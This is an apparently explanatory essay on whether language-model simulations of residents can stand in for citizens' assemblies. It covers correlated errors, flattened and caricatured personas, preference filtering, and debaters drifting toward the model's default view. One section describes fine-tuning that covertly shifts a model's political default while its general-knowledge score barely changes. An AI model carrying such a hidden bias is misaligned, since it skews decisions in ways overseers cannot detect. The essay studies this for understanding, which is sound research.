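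One persona, Tony, owned a small business. A delegate concluded that Tony wasn't indifferent to climate change, but that "he can't afford to care about it in that regard." Some groups then asked the panel how the university's policies would affect small businesses, closely following the model's suggested questions. They rejected most of the other suggestions, often because they were too general or repeated what the group already had. Delegates rated the software highly for starting discussion about missing perspectives, but gave its suggested questions the lowest ratings.

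This division of labour is sensible because Tony doesn't have to represent the average shopkeeper for his point about costs to be worth discussing, and the students could judge it for themselves. "Discursive representation" is a similar idea, which puts more weight on whether a deliberation includes the relevant arguments and ways of reasoning than on who takes part. In *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes*, Veri applies it by modelling simulated speakers on patterns of argument from real citizens' assemblies.

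The model still selects which absent groups to represent, and in the student assembly it often selected local business owners and maintenance staff. Delegates can reject a weak argument from a persona, but they can't easily notice a missing group that neither they nor the model named. The later conference version of *The Empty Chair* also reports participants' doubts about whether language models can accurately describe underrepresented groups, which are the groups most likely to need this kind of representation.

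Delegates reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them after the exercise, but they had also spent the day talking to one another, so the software may not have caused the change. The study had no comparison group, and ordinary role-play might have worked equally well. One delegate feared that assemblies would use simulated people as "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices." Fulay and Roy share this concern. They also note that they didn't ask any local business owners whether personas like Tony represented their views.

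## The view that the simulated public is one model in several voices

Critics of the optimistic view object that one model plays all six residents in the town council's simulated meeting, a problem that better personas may not solve. The six speeches may therefore be versions of one opinion. Members of a real assembly formed their opinions separately, in different jobs and families, and much of the value of their discussion comes from having to deal with views they didn't start with.

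### Why extra voices can add so little

The effect of lost independence is easiest to calculate for questions with a right answer. If three advisers are each right 82% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 91% of the time. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested this with three different language models of roughly that accuracy, using them to determine how events in prediction markets had turned out. Voting raised accuracy by about one percentage point instead of nine, because the models tended to fail on the same questions.

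If *n* members of a group average their estimates, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ, the group is worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent members. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.591 between different small models making rough numerical estimates. Thirty such estimates are therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones, and a million about 1.69. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show mathematically that majority voting has a similar limit, because shared errors can leave a minimum error rate that adding voters doesn't remove.

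Those groups mixed different models, while most simulated deliberations use copies of one. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a Claude model judged a teammate, and all three were wrong 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Mixing models removed only part of the excess.

The night shelter question has no right answer, so a resident's opinion can't be an error in this sense. But if the model tends to omit some concern, that concern will probably be missing from all six speeches, and a unanimous vote would be weak evidence of what the town's residents think. Personas are supposed to make the speeches more independent by giving each speaker a different starting point.

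### The argument of *The Deliberative Deficit*

Flechtner turns the worry about independence into an argument about democracy, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Many political questions have no correct answer, so the point of deliberating on them is to work through different perspectives.
2. A polite, well-argued discussion doesn't prove that anyone has done this.
3. Groups of language models start with too little difference to work through.
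4. Discussion doesn't change their opinions in the way it changes people's.
5. Giving the models different personas doesn't fix the problem.

Hence his claim that the difference from a real deliberation is one of kind.

The opening premise, which comes from democratic theory, is that deliberation should produce "meta-consensus", a shared understanding of how the relevant considerations bear on the choice, even among people who still vote differently. Flechtner acknowledges that someone who thinks democracy is mainly about counting preferences fairly could reject this premise.

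The rest depends on evidence, mostly from a benchmark that *Can LLMs deliberate?* also describes. The benchmark covers 1,980 runs with groups of five AI participants on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. A third of the runs left out the discussion to show how much discussion changes the answers. By an automated measure of justification, respect and engagement, the models' discussions scored about as well as a human deliberative poll, with 2.94 out of 4 against 2.98.

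Flechtner uses the Deliberative Reason Index to measure something other than how politely participants talk. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank policies before and after the discussion. For each pair of participants, the researchers calculate how closely their ratings correlate and how closely their rankings correlate, then take the gap between the two correlations. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap.

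For example, the bus driver and the charity worker might have a correlation of −0.4 on considerations and −0.5 on policies. They disagree on both, but the gap is only 0.1 because their different priorities account for their different conclusions. The nurse and the shopkeeper might have a correlation of 0.6 on considerations and −0.2 on policies. Their gap is 0.8 because they share most of their concerns but favor different policies. If the average gap across the group is 0.45, the index is 0.1.

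In the human assemblies, deliberation raised the index by about 0.099. For the models it rose by 0.029, and only when their instructions explained how to deliberate. The models did best on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and got worse on some ethical questions, such as how a Swedish city should treat begging.

The benchmark also measured how far apart the participants' answers were. Before deliberation, the average distance was 18.8 between two people and about 6.5 between two AI participants. Combining models from different developers raised the AI figure to only 9.5. After deliberation, people were closer together by 1.2, while the models were further apart by 0.3 to 0.4. Flechtner treats this difference in direction as important, but both changes are only around 5% of the starting distance. The models' movement apart also doesn't fit easily with other research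 in which simulated debaters drift toward the model's own opinion.

The two measures aren't fully separate either. Five identical speakers would score a perfect 1 on the index before deliberating, so their score couldn't rise. Groups that start out alike may therefore have less room to improve, and the models' small gain could partly reflect their lack of diversity.

### Where that argument is weakest

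The argument depends most on its premise about personas, which has the least support. The participants in the main benchmark had no personas and ran at temperature zero, which means the model always picked its most likely next word. It's no surprise that five copies of an assistant with the same instructions gave similar answers, and nobody proposes to represent a town with identical copies of an assistant.

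Flechtner tested personas only in a pilot of 60 discussions on three topics. The researchers sorted real assembly members into five clusters by their opinions, and a language model wrote a persona for each cluster. The personas raised the starting distance from about 7.5 to 27.7, but the index still didn't improve. Real participants moved closer together on policies (by 0.104) more than on considerations (by 0.077). The simulated ones moved closer on considerations (by 0.066) and hardly at all on policies. According to Flechtner, this means the models adjust their reasons to fit their conclusions, while people do the opposite.

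There are simpler explanations. The instructions required each participant to hold its viewpoint "consistently" in both the survey and the discussion. Flechtner based the personas on considerations alone so that their policy views could change, but the model that wrote the personas was instructed to include the policies each person would support or oppose. If a participant's description commits it to preserving the old bridge and it must stick to that description, it probably won't rank preservation lower after the discussion.

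The simulation also gave each cluster one seat regardless of size. On the energy topic, the five clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, so one unusual citizen had as much of a voice as fourteen others. The persona writer received only the five considerations on which a cluster differed most from the average, which was likely to exaggerate the differences. This probably helps explain why the simulated group ended up disagreeing much more than the real one.

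There is good evidence that ordinary models with ordinary instructions don't deliberate as people do. The evidence is much weaker against the kind of simulation Leike had in mind, which uses models trained on records of real deliberation. Flechtner says he didn't test fine-tuned models.

### Flattening and caricature

The benchmark had too little variety without personas and too much with them. Flattening and caricature are different failures, and fixing one can cause the other. Twenty simulated pensioners who all mildly opposed the shelter because of the noise would be a flat group, while a pensioner who brings every question back to his pension is a caricature. A panel with one caricature from each group can look diverse even though each member stands in for thousands of people who disagree among themselves.

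*Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested for flattening by comparing four language models with 3,200 people in the United States. The study covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability, plus combinations of race and gender. For each identity, the researchers collected 100 written answers per question from people and 100 from each model, on subjects such as immigration, whether a message was offensive, and what it is like to be a member of the group.

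They measured variety in several ways, because no single measure is convincing for free text. One was the share of words and word pairs that were rare in the other answers. For two others, they used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together, and calculated how spread out the answers were. They also sorted the answers into five categories and counted how many each group used.

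All four models gave less varied answers than people on nearly every measure. The 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five categories. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training, which rewards the most likely continuation, and the most likely answer is usually the typical one. The developers of one model had removed moralising answers from its tuning data, but its answers were also less varied than people's, so safety training can't be the whole cause. Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem, because GPT-4 started producing nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

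The study also tested whether simulated people resemble real members of a group or an outsider's idea of them. Some participants answered as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then compared each model's answers with both sets. On the question about life in America, six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The simulated answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people.

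A likely reason is that online text rarely states who wrote it. A passage containing the words "a blind person" may well have been written by someone sighted. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". People with impaired vision presumably have opinions on immigration that aren't about their eyesight. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often brought the answers closer to those of real Black participants, though white names helped less.

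Wang and colleagues did not find this problem when the task was to judge whether messages were offensive, and on political questions it mostly didn't affect the simulated white people. Their models date from 2023, but Park and colleagues still found flattening in 2026 with a much newer model and two-hour interviews. In Jang and colleagues' Korean simulation, characters with the same demographic details often gave identical answers.

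Caricature needs another measure, because a group's answers can differ from everyone else's for good reasons. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposed a two-part measure that later work has continued to use, including *Shachi* (2025), a framework for building simulations. The first part, individuation, is whether a program can tell the persona's answers from those of an unspecified "person" on the same topic. If it can't, there is no caricature.

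The second part is exaggeration. The researchers collect what the model writes for the persona with no topic, and what it writes on the topic with no persona. They use the words that distinguish these two sets to draw a line from "typical of the topic" to "typical of the persona". If *s* is the position of the simulated answers on this line, *t* the position of the answers with no persona and *p* the position of the answers with no topic, then

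exaggeration = (*s* − *t*) / (*p* − *t*).

A score of 0 means the persona talks about the topic like anyone else, and a score of 1 means it talks as if it had been given no topic and only performs its identity.

When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate posts to an online forum, exaggeration was highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. Broad topics also produced more exaggeration than narrow ones. If this holds for newer models, the council should ask about a forty-bed shelter two streets from a school rather than about homelessness in general.

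A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes. The simulated women had low scores, but one, given no topic, wrote a post praising her new vacuum cleaner.

### Bias in the cast list

Most of these tests used personas of a few words. Adding detail, an obvious remedy, can make things worse if the model supplies it. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used six openly available models to create roughly a million personas of Americans. The simplest kind contained only census information such as age, sex, race and state, with nothing written by a model. In the second kind, the model added facts such as income and occupation from fixed lists. In the third, it also added open-ended details, including political affiliation, and in the fullest, it wrote a free description of the person.

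The researchers then asked the simulated Americans how they would vote in the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. Personas with only census information came closest to the real results. The more a model had written about the personas, the further left the vote moved. When Meta's Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the fullest descriptions and cast the votes, the Democrats, who lost the real 2024 election, won every state that year.

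The pattern extended beyond politics. As personas became more detailed, they increasingly preferred an expensive green car to a cheap polluting one, a humanities degree to a scientific one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Longer descriptions were also more cheerful. They often used words such as "proud", "family" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship. Li and colleagues suspect that this cheerful tone helps to cause the political tilt, but they didn't test it by writing gloomier personas.

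When different models voted on behalf of personas that another model had written, the problem remained. So changing only the model that speaks for the personas won't remove the influence of the model that wrote them. The direction of the bias varies. Yi-34B, a Chinese model, leaned clearly to the right in the simulated 2020 election.

Detail can make simulations more accurate, as Park and colleagues found when they used long interviews. The effect of detail seems to depend on whether it came from the person being simulated.

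An organiser might instead try to correct the bias by making every persona fair-minded and kind. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, tested something similar by giving three models personalities high or low in traits such as honesty and agreeableness. They distinguished the tone of a model's writing from the gap in how it treats different groups. Suppose a model's sentences about two religious groups score 0.2 and 0.3 on a scale of positive feeling. If a kinder persona raises the scores to 0.5 and 0.6, the model sounds nicer but treats the groups just as unequally.

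This is mostly what happened. The personas often changed the tone, but only a small minority of the 144 combinations of model, personality and subject showed a reliable change in the gap, and some of those changes widened it. GPT-4o-mini's gap between racial groups narrowed by up to 0.11 with some personalities, while its gap between religious groups widened by up to 0.10 with others. Telling simulated residents to be nice therefore seems an unreliable way to make them fair, though Feng and colleagues used short lists of personality traits, and a full life story might work differently.

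### What a perfect simulator couldn't do

Better engineering might fix all the problems described so far. Flechtner's own tests could show that even the difference in kind he describes had disappeared, if a future model's simulated participants started out disagreeing as much as people do and changed their views in the same way.

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024), Lazar and Manuali judge uses of language models by six democratic values. They conclude that even proxies that worked well would fail on three of them: participation, transformation and conciliation.

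In the shelter case, participation means that residents govern themselves only if they do some of the governing. A bus driver whose vote the council predicts correctly has still not taken part. Transformation is the effect of deliberation on the people who do it. A neighbour who spends a weekend arguing with a charity worker may change their views, or at least better understand why others hold theirs, but if the conversation is simulated, neither of them learns anything. Conciliation concerns the people who lose the vote, who have more reason to accept the shelter if they could argue against it and heard an answer from those who outvoted them.

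This view gives a strong reason not to let a simulation decide, but little reason to avoid using one as a rehearsal before a real meeting. Leike would agree with much of it, but he might add that a chatbot faces millions of value questions, so people can take part only by choosing the rules and checking how the system applies them.

It is also unclear how much an ordinary mini-public offers on these three counts. In a town of 50,000, an assembly of 100 leaves out 49,900 people, who do not take part in the deliberation and are not transformed by it. They may still find it easier to accept a decision made by neighbours when they could have been chosen by lot to join them.

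### "Real panels are flawed too"

Defenders of simulation can reply that critics compare it with an ideal that doesn't exist. Real panels are small, and the people who accept an invitation tend to have free weekends and an interest in politics. The human data for the three topics in Flechtner's pilot came from 29, 41 and 56 people. Samples in social science are often unrepresentative too, and Cheng and colleagues note that studies of human behaviour rely too heavily on American college students.

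The reply is effective against anyone who rejects simulation only because it is unrepresentative. A simulation built on interviews with a broad sample could well reflect a town's opinions better than a dozen volunteers in a church hall. Demanding perfect accuracy only of the simulation would be unreasonable.

It doesn't deal with the loss of independence. Lazar and Manuali point out that the biases of separate people tend to cancel out, while a model's bias affects everything people use it for. If the errors of a hundred simulated residents correlate at only 0.1, their average is about as accurate as the average of nine independent residents. Real volunteers aren't fully independent either, because the same kinds of people tend to stay at home. But organisers know roughly who is missing and can recruit them, and an assembly in the next town will make some different mistakes, whereas a simulation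 there using the same model would probably repeat the same ones.

The optimists' best answer is to base each persona on a long interview with a different person, which should make what the personas say depend more on those people and less on the model. That may be worth the effort for a national survey with a thousand questions. But for a single decision about a shelter, the council would have to interview residents for two hours each, and it could instead spend that time asking them about the shelter.

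## The view that the model's influence is a legitimate filter

Some people would deliberately keep some of the model's influence on a simulated deliberation. They argue that a deliberation meant to guide a powerful AI system shouldn't pass on cruel, prejudiced or mistaken views just because people hold them. An accurate simulation of a town that despises homeless people would produce a contemptuous policy, and on this view the simulation's accuracy wouldn't justify that policy.

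Scott Alexander gives a blunt version of this view in his Astral Codex Ten post. He expects that a model told to act as ethically as possible would favour upper-class Western values, because upper-class Westerners wrote most of the moral philosophy it learned from. He is fine with that, being one of them, and doesn't want the model to give 5% of its attention to the values of ISIS. He also wonders whether a debate between the great poets, philosophers and saints would be more interesting than one between a plumber from Ohio and a barista from Philadelphia.

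It's easy to accept a filter that lets your own values through. The plumber would need a reason to accept it that doesn't depend on sharing Alexander's background, and two older arguments are attempts to provide one.

### Harsanyi and the spiteful part of a person

The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi defined a society's welfare as the sum or average of how well its members' preferences are satisfied. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he held that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for that person, but he made two large exceptions to accepting people's wants as they are.

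One exception is for preferences based on mistakes. Harsanyi distinguished *manifest* preferences, which people reveal through their behaviour, from *true* preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a fit state to choose. He counted only true preferences towards welfare. A resident who opposes the night shelter because he wrongly believes it will close the school may not truly oppose it.

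The other exception is for ill will, even in people who are calm and fully informed. Harsanyi excluded preferences based on "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" because he held that our moral duties to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy. Goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt somebody else out of spite. The spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality", so his other preferences still count.

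Suppose four residents each gain 2 points of welfare from the shelter, and two neighbours each lose 7. The total is 8 − 14 = −6, and the shelter fails. Now suppose 3 of the 7 points each neighbour loses come from noise and 4 from disgust at the people who would sleep there. Without the disgust, the total is 8 − 6 = +2, and the shelter passes.

Noise and disgust are easy to tell apart in theory, but resentment is harder to classify. A neighbour may resent the shelter because the council puts every such project in the poor part of town, which is also a complaint about fairness. Harsanyi knew he had no general rule for such cases. He mentioned an earlier philosopher, Leonard Nelson, who had separated legitimate from illegitimate interests without giving a clear test, and left the search for one to another occasion.

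### Goodin's grounds for laundering

The political philosopher Robert Goodin tried to find such grounds within people's own preferences, in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). He first distinguished output filters, which rule out certain decisions, as a constitutional right does, from input filters, which exclude certain preferences from being counted when the decision is made.

Goodin thought rights were not enough. A right might stop the town from driving homeless people out, but spite could still affect how residents vote on every remaining option. He also thought that a government that counts degrading preferences disrespects the people they degrade, whatever it then decides.

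He gave five grounds for leaving a preference out:

- People's choices can misreport what they want, for instance when they lack information.
- People may agree, or would agree, to mutual tolerance, in which each gives up the wish to meddle in the others' lives.
- Someone may wish not to have a preference. A resident ashamed of flinching at rough sleepers would want the council to ignore the flinch.
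- A preference may conflict with something the person is committed to without admitting it. Goodin borrowed the example of a driver who won't wear a seat belt, although all his plans require him to stay alive.
- The process of adding up preferences has a purpose. Here he followed Harsanyi: if sympathy is the reason for counting people's wishes at all, it can't be a reason to count a sadist's.

Goodin applied the point about hidden commitments to sadists. He argued that humiliating a man is more satisfying than kicking a dog only because society recognises the man's greater dignity, so the sadist's pleasure depends on public respect for human dignity. The argument is ingenious but applies only to people who enjoy humiliating others. A neighbour who just wants rough sleepers out of sight doesn't need anyone to recognise their dignity.

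Apart from the argument taken from Harsanyi, these grounds appeal to things the overruled person wants or would agree to, so a plumber has some reason to accept them. They are much weaker in a simulation. The bus driver is ashamed of his flinch only if somebody wrote the shame into him, and a model could give any character a deeper wish that justifies ignoring what he says. A real person can deny having the wish. Goodin relied on this check, since he expected officials to answer afterwards to voters, who might or might not be grateful, but simulated residents can't vote anybody out.

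Goodin also observed that people often launder their own preferences. When they speak as citizens, they tend to give public-spirited reasons and keep the selfish ones back. He cited anthropologists who found that Thai villagers voted on public works quite differently from how they had said they would, because the good of the community came to matter more to them during the discussion. A defender of polite simulations could say that a real bus driver at a microphone would also mind his language, and he probably would, but he would choose for himself what to hold back.

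### Speech, counting and idealisation

The word "filter" can refer to at least three interventions in a simulated meeting. A filter on speech limits which positions a simulated resident may express. A filter on counting lets the resident say anything but gives some preferences no weight in the result. An idealising filter changes the resident before the meeting starts, making them better informed, calmer or kinder than the real person.

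Suppose a councillor is reading the transcript of the shelter debate. The bus driver has said that the men who would sleep there are vermin, and that his granddaughter walks past that door every morning. The councillor wants the remark left in, because people in the town do say such things and somebody should answer them. In deciding the result, she would count his fear for his granddaughter but not his contempt. She would be annoyed to learn that the model had made him kinder and given him a thorough knowledge of the crime figures, because no such man lives in her town. She therefore accepts a filter on which views count towards the result, but not one that limits what participants can say or one that idealises them.

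Her position is consistent and close to Goodin's. He wrote that the important thing is to stop the government from officially recognising perverse preferences, rather than to stop people from having or voicing them. The one limit on speech he proposed was to extend the courtesy rules of parliamentary debate to protect citizens as well as fellow members. He admitted that this would keep racist justifications out of the official record but wouldn't stop racist laws from passing. He still valued the gesture because it protects people's self-respect.

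Harsanyi's exclusion of malice is also a filter on which preferences count, and his appeal to true preferences supports some idealisation, but neither is an argument for leaving views unsaid. Safety training acts most directly on what the model says. If it turns the bus driver's outburst into "I have some concerns about the location", the councillor can't discount his contempt, because she no longer knows about it, and she may never hear about the granddaughter. The philosophers' case for a filter therefore doesn't automatically cover the filter that developers are best placed to install. Whether it covers the imprints that researchers have observed is a separate question.

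### What the developers say they intend

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document on how their models should behave, and many of the rules concern how the assistant itself should speak. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec* lists several defaults from the 2024 version of OpenAI's document, including taking an objective point of view, encouraging fairness and kindness, discouraging hate, and not trying to change anyone's mind. These defaults are reasonable for a chatbot answering a question about immigration, but they make little sense for a character in a debate, who is there to change minds.

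OpenAI reorganised the Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the company removed most of its detailed style rules and added principles on social norms and on helping users make up their own minds. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the company also removed passages on kindness and loving humanity, and that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

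The new Spec discourages idealisation. OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone "really" wants", or what a future society should choose. The model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its forecast of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has made. A council does roughly that when it adopts the result of a simulated deliberation. However, OpenAI's advice assumes a user who is present and can answer back, while the people a simulation represents are usually absent. The Spec also has a rule that mentions simulations, but it is about the side effects of the model's actions, which the model should treat as real even when a task looks like a simulation or a test.

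OpenAI also prefers to put the filter in written instructions rather than the model's own judgement. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

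*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026 version) allows a business that builds on Anthropic's model, Claude, to give it a persona and change its default behaviour within Anthropic's usage policies. For example, the business may ask for depictions of violence in fiction, though Claude can still use its judgement if the request is for something that would incite real violence. It also says that when Claude negotiates on someone's behalf, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

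Negotiating for a client is fairly close to arguing for a resident whose views the model doesn't share, except that the client can complain about the result. The constitution also covers one copy of Claude directing others, which is how a program might run six simulated residents. The directing copy then has the standing of a business or user giving instructions. Anthropic asks Claude to be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, but this guidance is for agents doing a job and doesn't settle how rude one fictional neighbour may be to another.

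One of Anthropic's rules could unintentionally bias a simulation. Anthropic wants Claude to be more careful with instructions that unlock unusual behaviour than with instructions that ask for restraint. If a business permits swearing and a later message of doubtful origin forbids it, Claude can stop swearing. This makes sense for a public chatbot that a stranger might be trying to trick, but in a simulation it would make it easier to get an overly mild bus driver than an accurate one.

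Neither company promises that its models match its document. OpenAI, as Cornelißen quotes it, admits that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The current online version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* contains a similar warning. The constitution also applies only to mainline, general-access models, so a specialised model might follow other rules. The documents are good evidence of which filter the companies would defend in public, but much weaker evidence of how a model filters what the simulated bus driver says.

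### Who sets the filter

The main objection is that whoever sets the filter partly determines the answer. In the shelter example, each neighbour lost 7 points, and the shelter passed because the filter removed the 4 that came from disgust. If only 2 had come from disgust, the total would have been 8 − 10 = −2, and the shelter would have failed even with the filter in place. The objection is stronger for a simulation because the split comes from the model, not from facts about real neighbours, and the developer may have shaped the idea of disgust that the model uses.

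The categories are also open to argument. A rule against counting any preference about how other people live would remove the charity worker's compassion along with the neighbour's contempt. Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) considers altruistic and antisocial preferences, political and moral ones, and personal ones based on preferences about others as candidates for laundering. Somebody has to decide which of these to exclude, and may later change their mind. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that Anthropic's document doesn't address who is in charge of changing it or who has to approve the changes.

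People who favour a filter reply that having no filter is also a choice. A council that gives disgust full weight has decided that the people who need the shelter should be worse off because of it. Even Yudkowsky, who refused to filter out hatred, accepted that this is a choice.

This is a good answer to the claim that a developer could avoid influencing the deliberation, but it doesn't show that the developer is the right one to choose what to filter out. A council can announce before the meeting that it will give contempt no weight, and residents who dislike the rule can vote the councillors out. Residents have no similar power over a company whose training softened the bus driver's speech, possibly without any council in mind.

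The councillor's filter on counting also has the practical advantage that the council can publish both totals, −6 with everything included and +2 without the disgust, so residents can see that the filter decided the outcome. A filter on speech leaves no second total to compare, because the model never wrote the words that would have gone into it.

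## Do simulated debaters converge on the model's own opinion?

Suppose the bus driver opposes the night shelter in his first speech and supports it, with conditions, by his third. In a real meeting, somebody probably persuaded him. In a simulated one, he could also be moving toward the facts, toward the midpoint between the two sides, or toward the model's default view. The transcript might look the same whichever is true, so we need experiments to tell these explanations apart.

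### Partisans and a neutral American

This line of research began with *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024). The paper staged debates on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, chosen as the issues that most divided Republicans and Democrats in a 2023 survey. A language model wrote life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats from instructions giving each party's position on all four issues. A third speaker's only instruction was "You are an American", so its answers show the model's default view.

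The program questioned every speaker privately before the debate and after each round, a procedure that Jang and colleagues later borrowed for their Korean debates. Each time, it asked the speaker to rate the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. The researchers ran each debate 40 times with different partisans and averaged the ratings. Their main results come from a version of GPT-3.5, and two smaller models behaved similarly, though all three are now very old.

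The neutral American barely moved, and the partisans moved toward it. On three of the issues its view was close to the Democrats', so the Republicans shifted a lot. On illegal immigration it favoured neither party, and both sides moved toward the middle. In one debate, a Republican called Andrew starts out doubting that humans alone cause climate change and ends up "open to finding a solution that balances both sides", though he still insists that illegal immigration is more urgent.

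When the researchers removed the neutral American from the debate, the partisans still moved toward the view it had held, which suggests that it hadn't simply persuaded them. Republicans also became more moderate when paired with other Republicans, with nobody arguing the other side, and so did pairs of Democrats. Real people can do the opposite. The researchers cite an experiment in England in which Labour and Conservative supporters became more polarised after discussing policy with their own side. The comparison is loose because the country and the issues were different, and the simulation had no human baseline of its own.

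The speakers also rated themselves, and a model's rating may not match what it writes in the debate. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had a separate model score the speeches instead. They tested five other models over ten rounds and replaced the topic of racism with abortion. Republicans again moved toward the neutral speaker, while Democrats mostly kept their positions. But on some topics, speakers from the same party hardened each other's views, so the finding that same-party speakers become more moderate is less certain than the others.

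Bandaru's team also found that the Republicans' positions shifted much more when the program announced that it was time for closing statements than when the debate continued without the announcement. These shifts were usually toward the Democrats.

### Changing the model but keeping the people

These results show that the speakers end up near the default view, but not that the default view causes this. To test for causation, Taubenfeld and colleagues changed the default view and reran the debates with the same personas.

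The researchers wrote 10 questions about American politics, such as how the country should handle immigration, and had the model write 90 more. A simulated Republican answered each question 20 times, for a total of 2,000 answers. They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on these answers. The training took less than ten minutes on one graphics card and used no text from real Republicans.

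Afterwards, the neutral American and both partisans rated climate change as less serious than before and illegal immigration as more serious. Fine-tuning on a simulated Democrat's answers generally had the opposite effect, though some ratings hardly changed. This resembles the thought experiment of rerunning the shelter meeting with a different model, and the shift in the end point is an imprint.

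The experiment shows less clearly how the influence works. A model trained on Republican answers may make every speech more Republican from the start, whether or not its speakers then drift. The training also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge, from 59.0% to 48.6% for the version used in the debates.

A variant avoided most of this damage. The researchers added a stage that trained the model to prefer Republican answers to Democratic ones, much as developers tune an assistant by training it on choices between two answers. In the debate on racism, the neutral American's final rating fell from 8.4 to 0.4, while the knowledge score fell only to 57.0%. A council that checked only the model's general ability would probably not notice this change in the debate.

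In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) ran a similar test with human-written text. They sorted Telegram messages about climate change into five levels of opinion and fine-tuned a separate version of a larger Mistral model on each level. The version trained on the most dismissive messages was drawn toward denying that climate change is an important issue. Five comparison models without this training were not drawn that way, even when playing a speaker who strongly held that view.

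### How a small pull decides the outcome

A made-up example shows how much a modest pull can do. Two speakers rate the seriousness of a problem at 2 and 9, and the model's default is 8. In each round, both speakers move 20% of the way to the default and 10% of the way toward each other. If *x* is a speaker's rating, *y* the other speaker's and *d* the default, the speaker's new rating is

*x* + 0.2(*d* − *x*) + 0.1(*y* − *x*).

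After one round, the lower speaker is at 2 + 1.2 + 0.7 = 3.9 and the higher one is at 9 − 0.2 − 0.7 = 8.1.

| Round | Lower speaker | Higher speaker | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 7.7 |

Without the pull to the default, the speakers would be at 2.7 and 8.3 after one round, and the mean would stay at 5.5 however long they talked, because they would move toward each other by equal amounts. Real persuasion can also change the mean, since one side may have better arguments, so a change doesn't prove a pull to the default.

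In the example, the distance between the mean and the default shrinks by 20% a round. More generally, if the pull is a fraction *a*, the distance after *t* rounds is (1 − *a*)*ᵗ* times the starting distance. For any *a* above 0, this goes to zero as *t* grows. The speakers also converge on each other, so both end up at the default wherever they started.

How soon this happens depends on the size of the pull. With a 20% pull, the mean covers about half the distance in three rounds. With a 1% pull, covering the same distance takes 69 rounds, and three rounds would move the mean only from 5.5 to about 5.6. A weak default could therefore be harmless in a short meeting but still determine the outcome of a simulation that runs for hundreds of turns.

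Speakers end up at the default only if they don't keep moving back toward their starting views. If each speaker also moved 20% of the way back to their own starting view in every round, the mean would settle at 6.75, halfway between the original mean and the default.

In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) estimated the strength of these forces by fitting equations of this kind to discussions among 30 simulated speakers. They used three families of open models and three topics: climate change, vaccines and gun control. Adding a pull toward one opinion shared by all speakers reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. The shared opinion had a weight of 0.17 to 0.37 in each update, while a speaker's starting opinion had at most 0.04. In the example, with weights of 0.2 for the default and 0.04 for the starting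 views, the mean would settle at about 7.6, close to the default of 8.

The low weight for starting opinions is surprising because the program kept reminding speakers of the position it had assigned them. However, the shared opinion in the equation is the value that best fits the data, so it could include effects of the instructions or quirks in how the software turns posts into numbers, as well as the model's own view.

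The speakers' influence on one another varied much more. On gun control, it was close to nothing with Llama 3.1, but with Gemma 3 it had more effect than the shared opinion. Brockers and colleagues also measured the two influences separately, using pairs of speakers, six models and 12 topics. In every model, the pull toward a fixed opinion on the topic explained more of the change in speakers' positions than any other single factor. But in the two most capable models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1, the other speaker's influence tended to be as strong or stronger. Speakers in those two models also changed their positions least, so this may be partly due to a weaker pull toward the fixed opinion rather than a greater influence between speakers.

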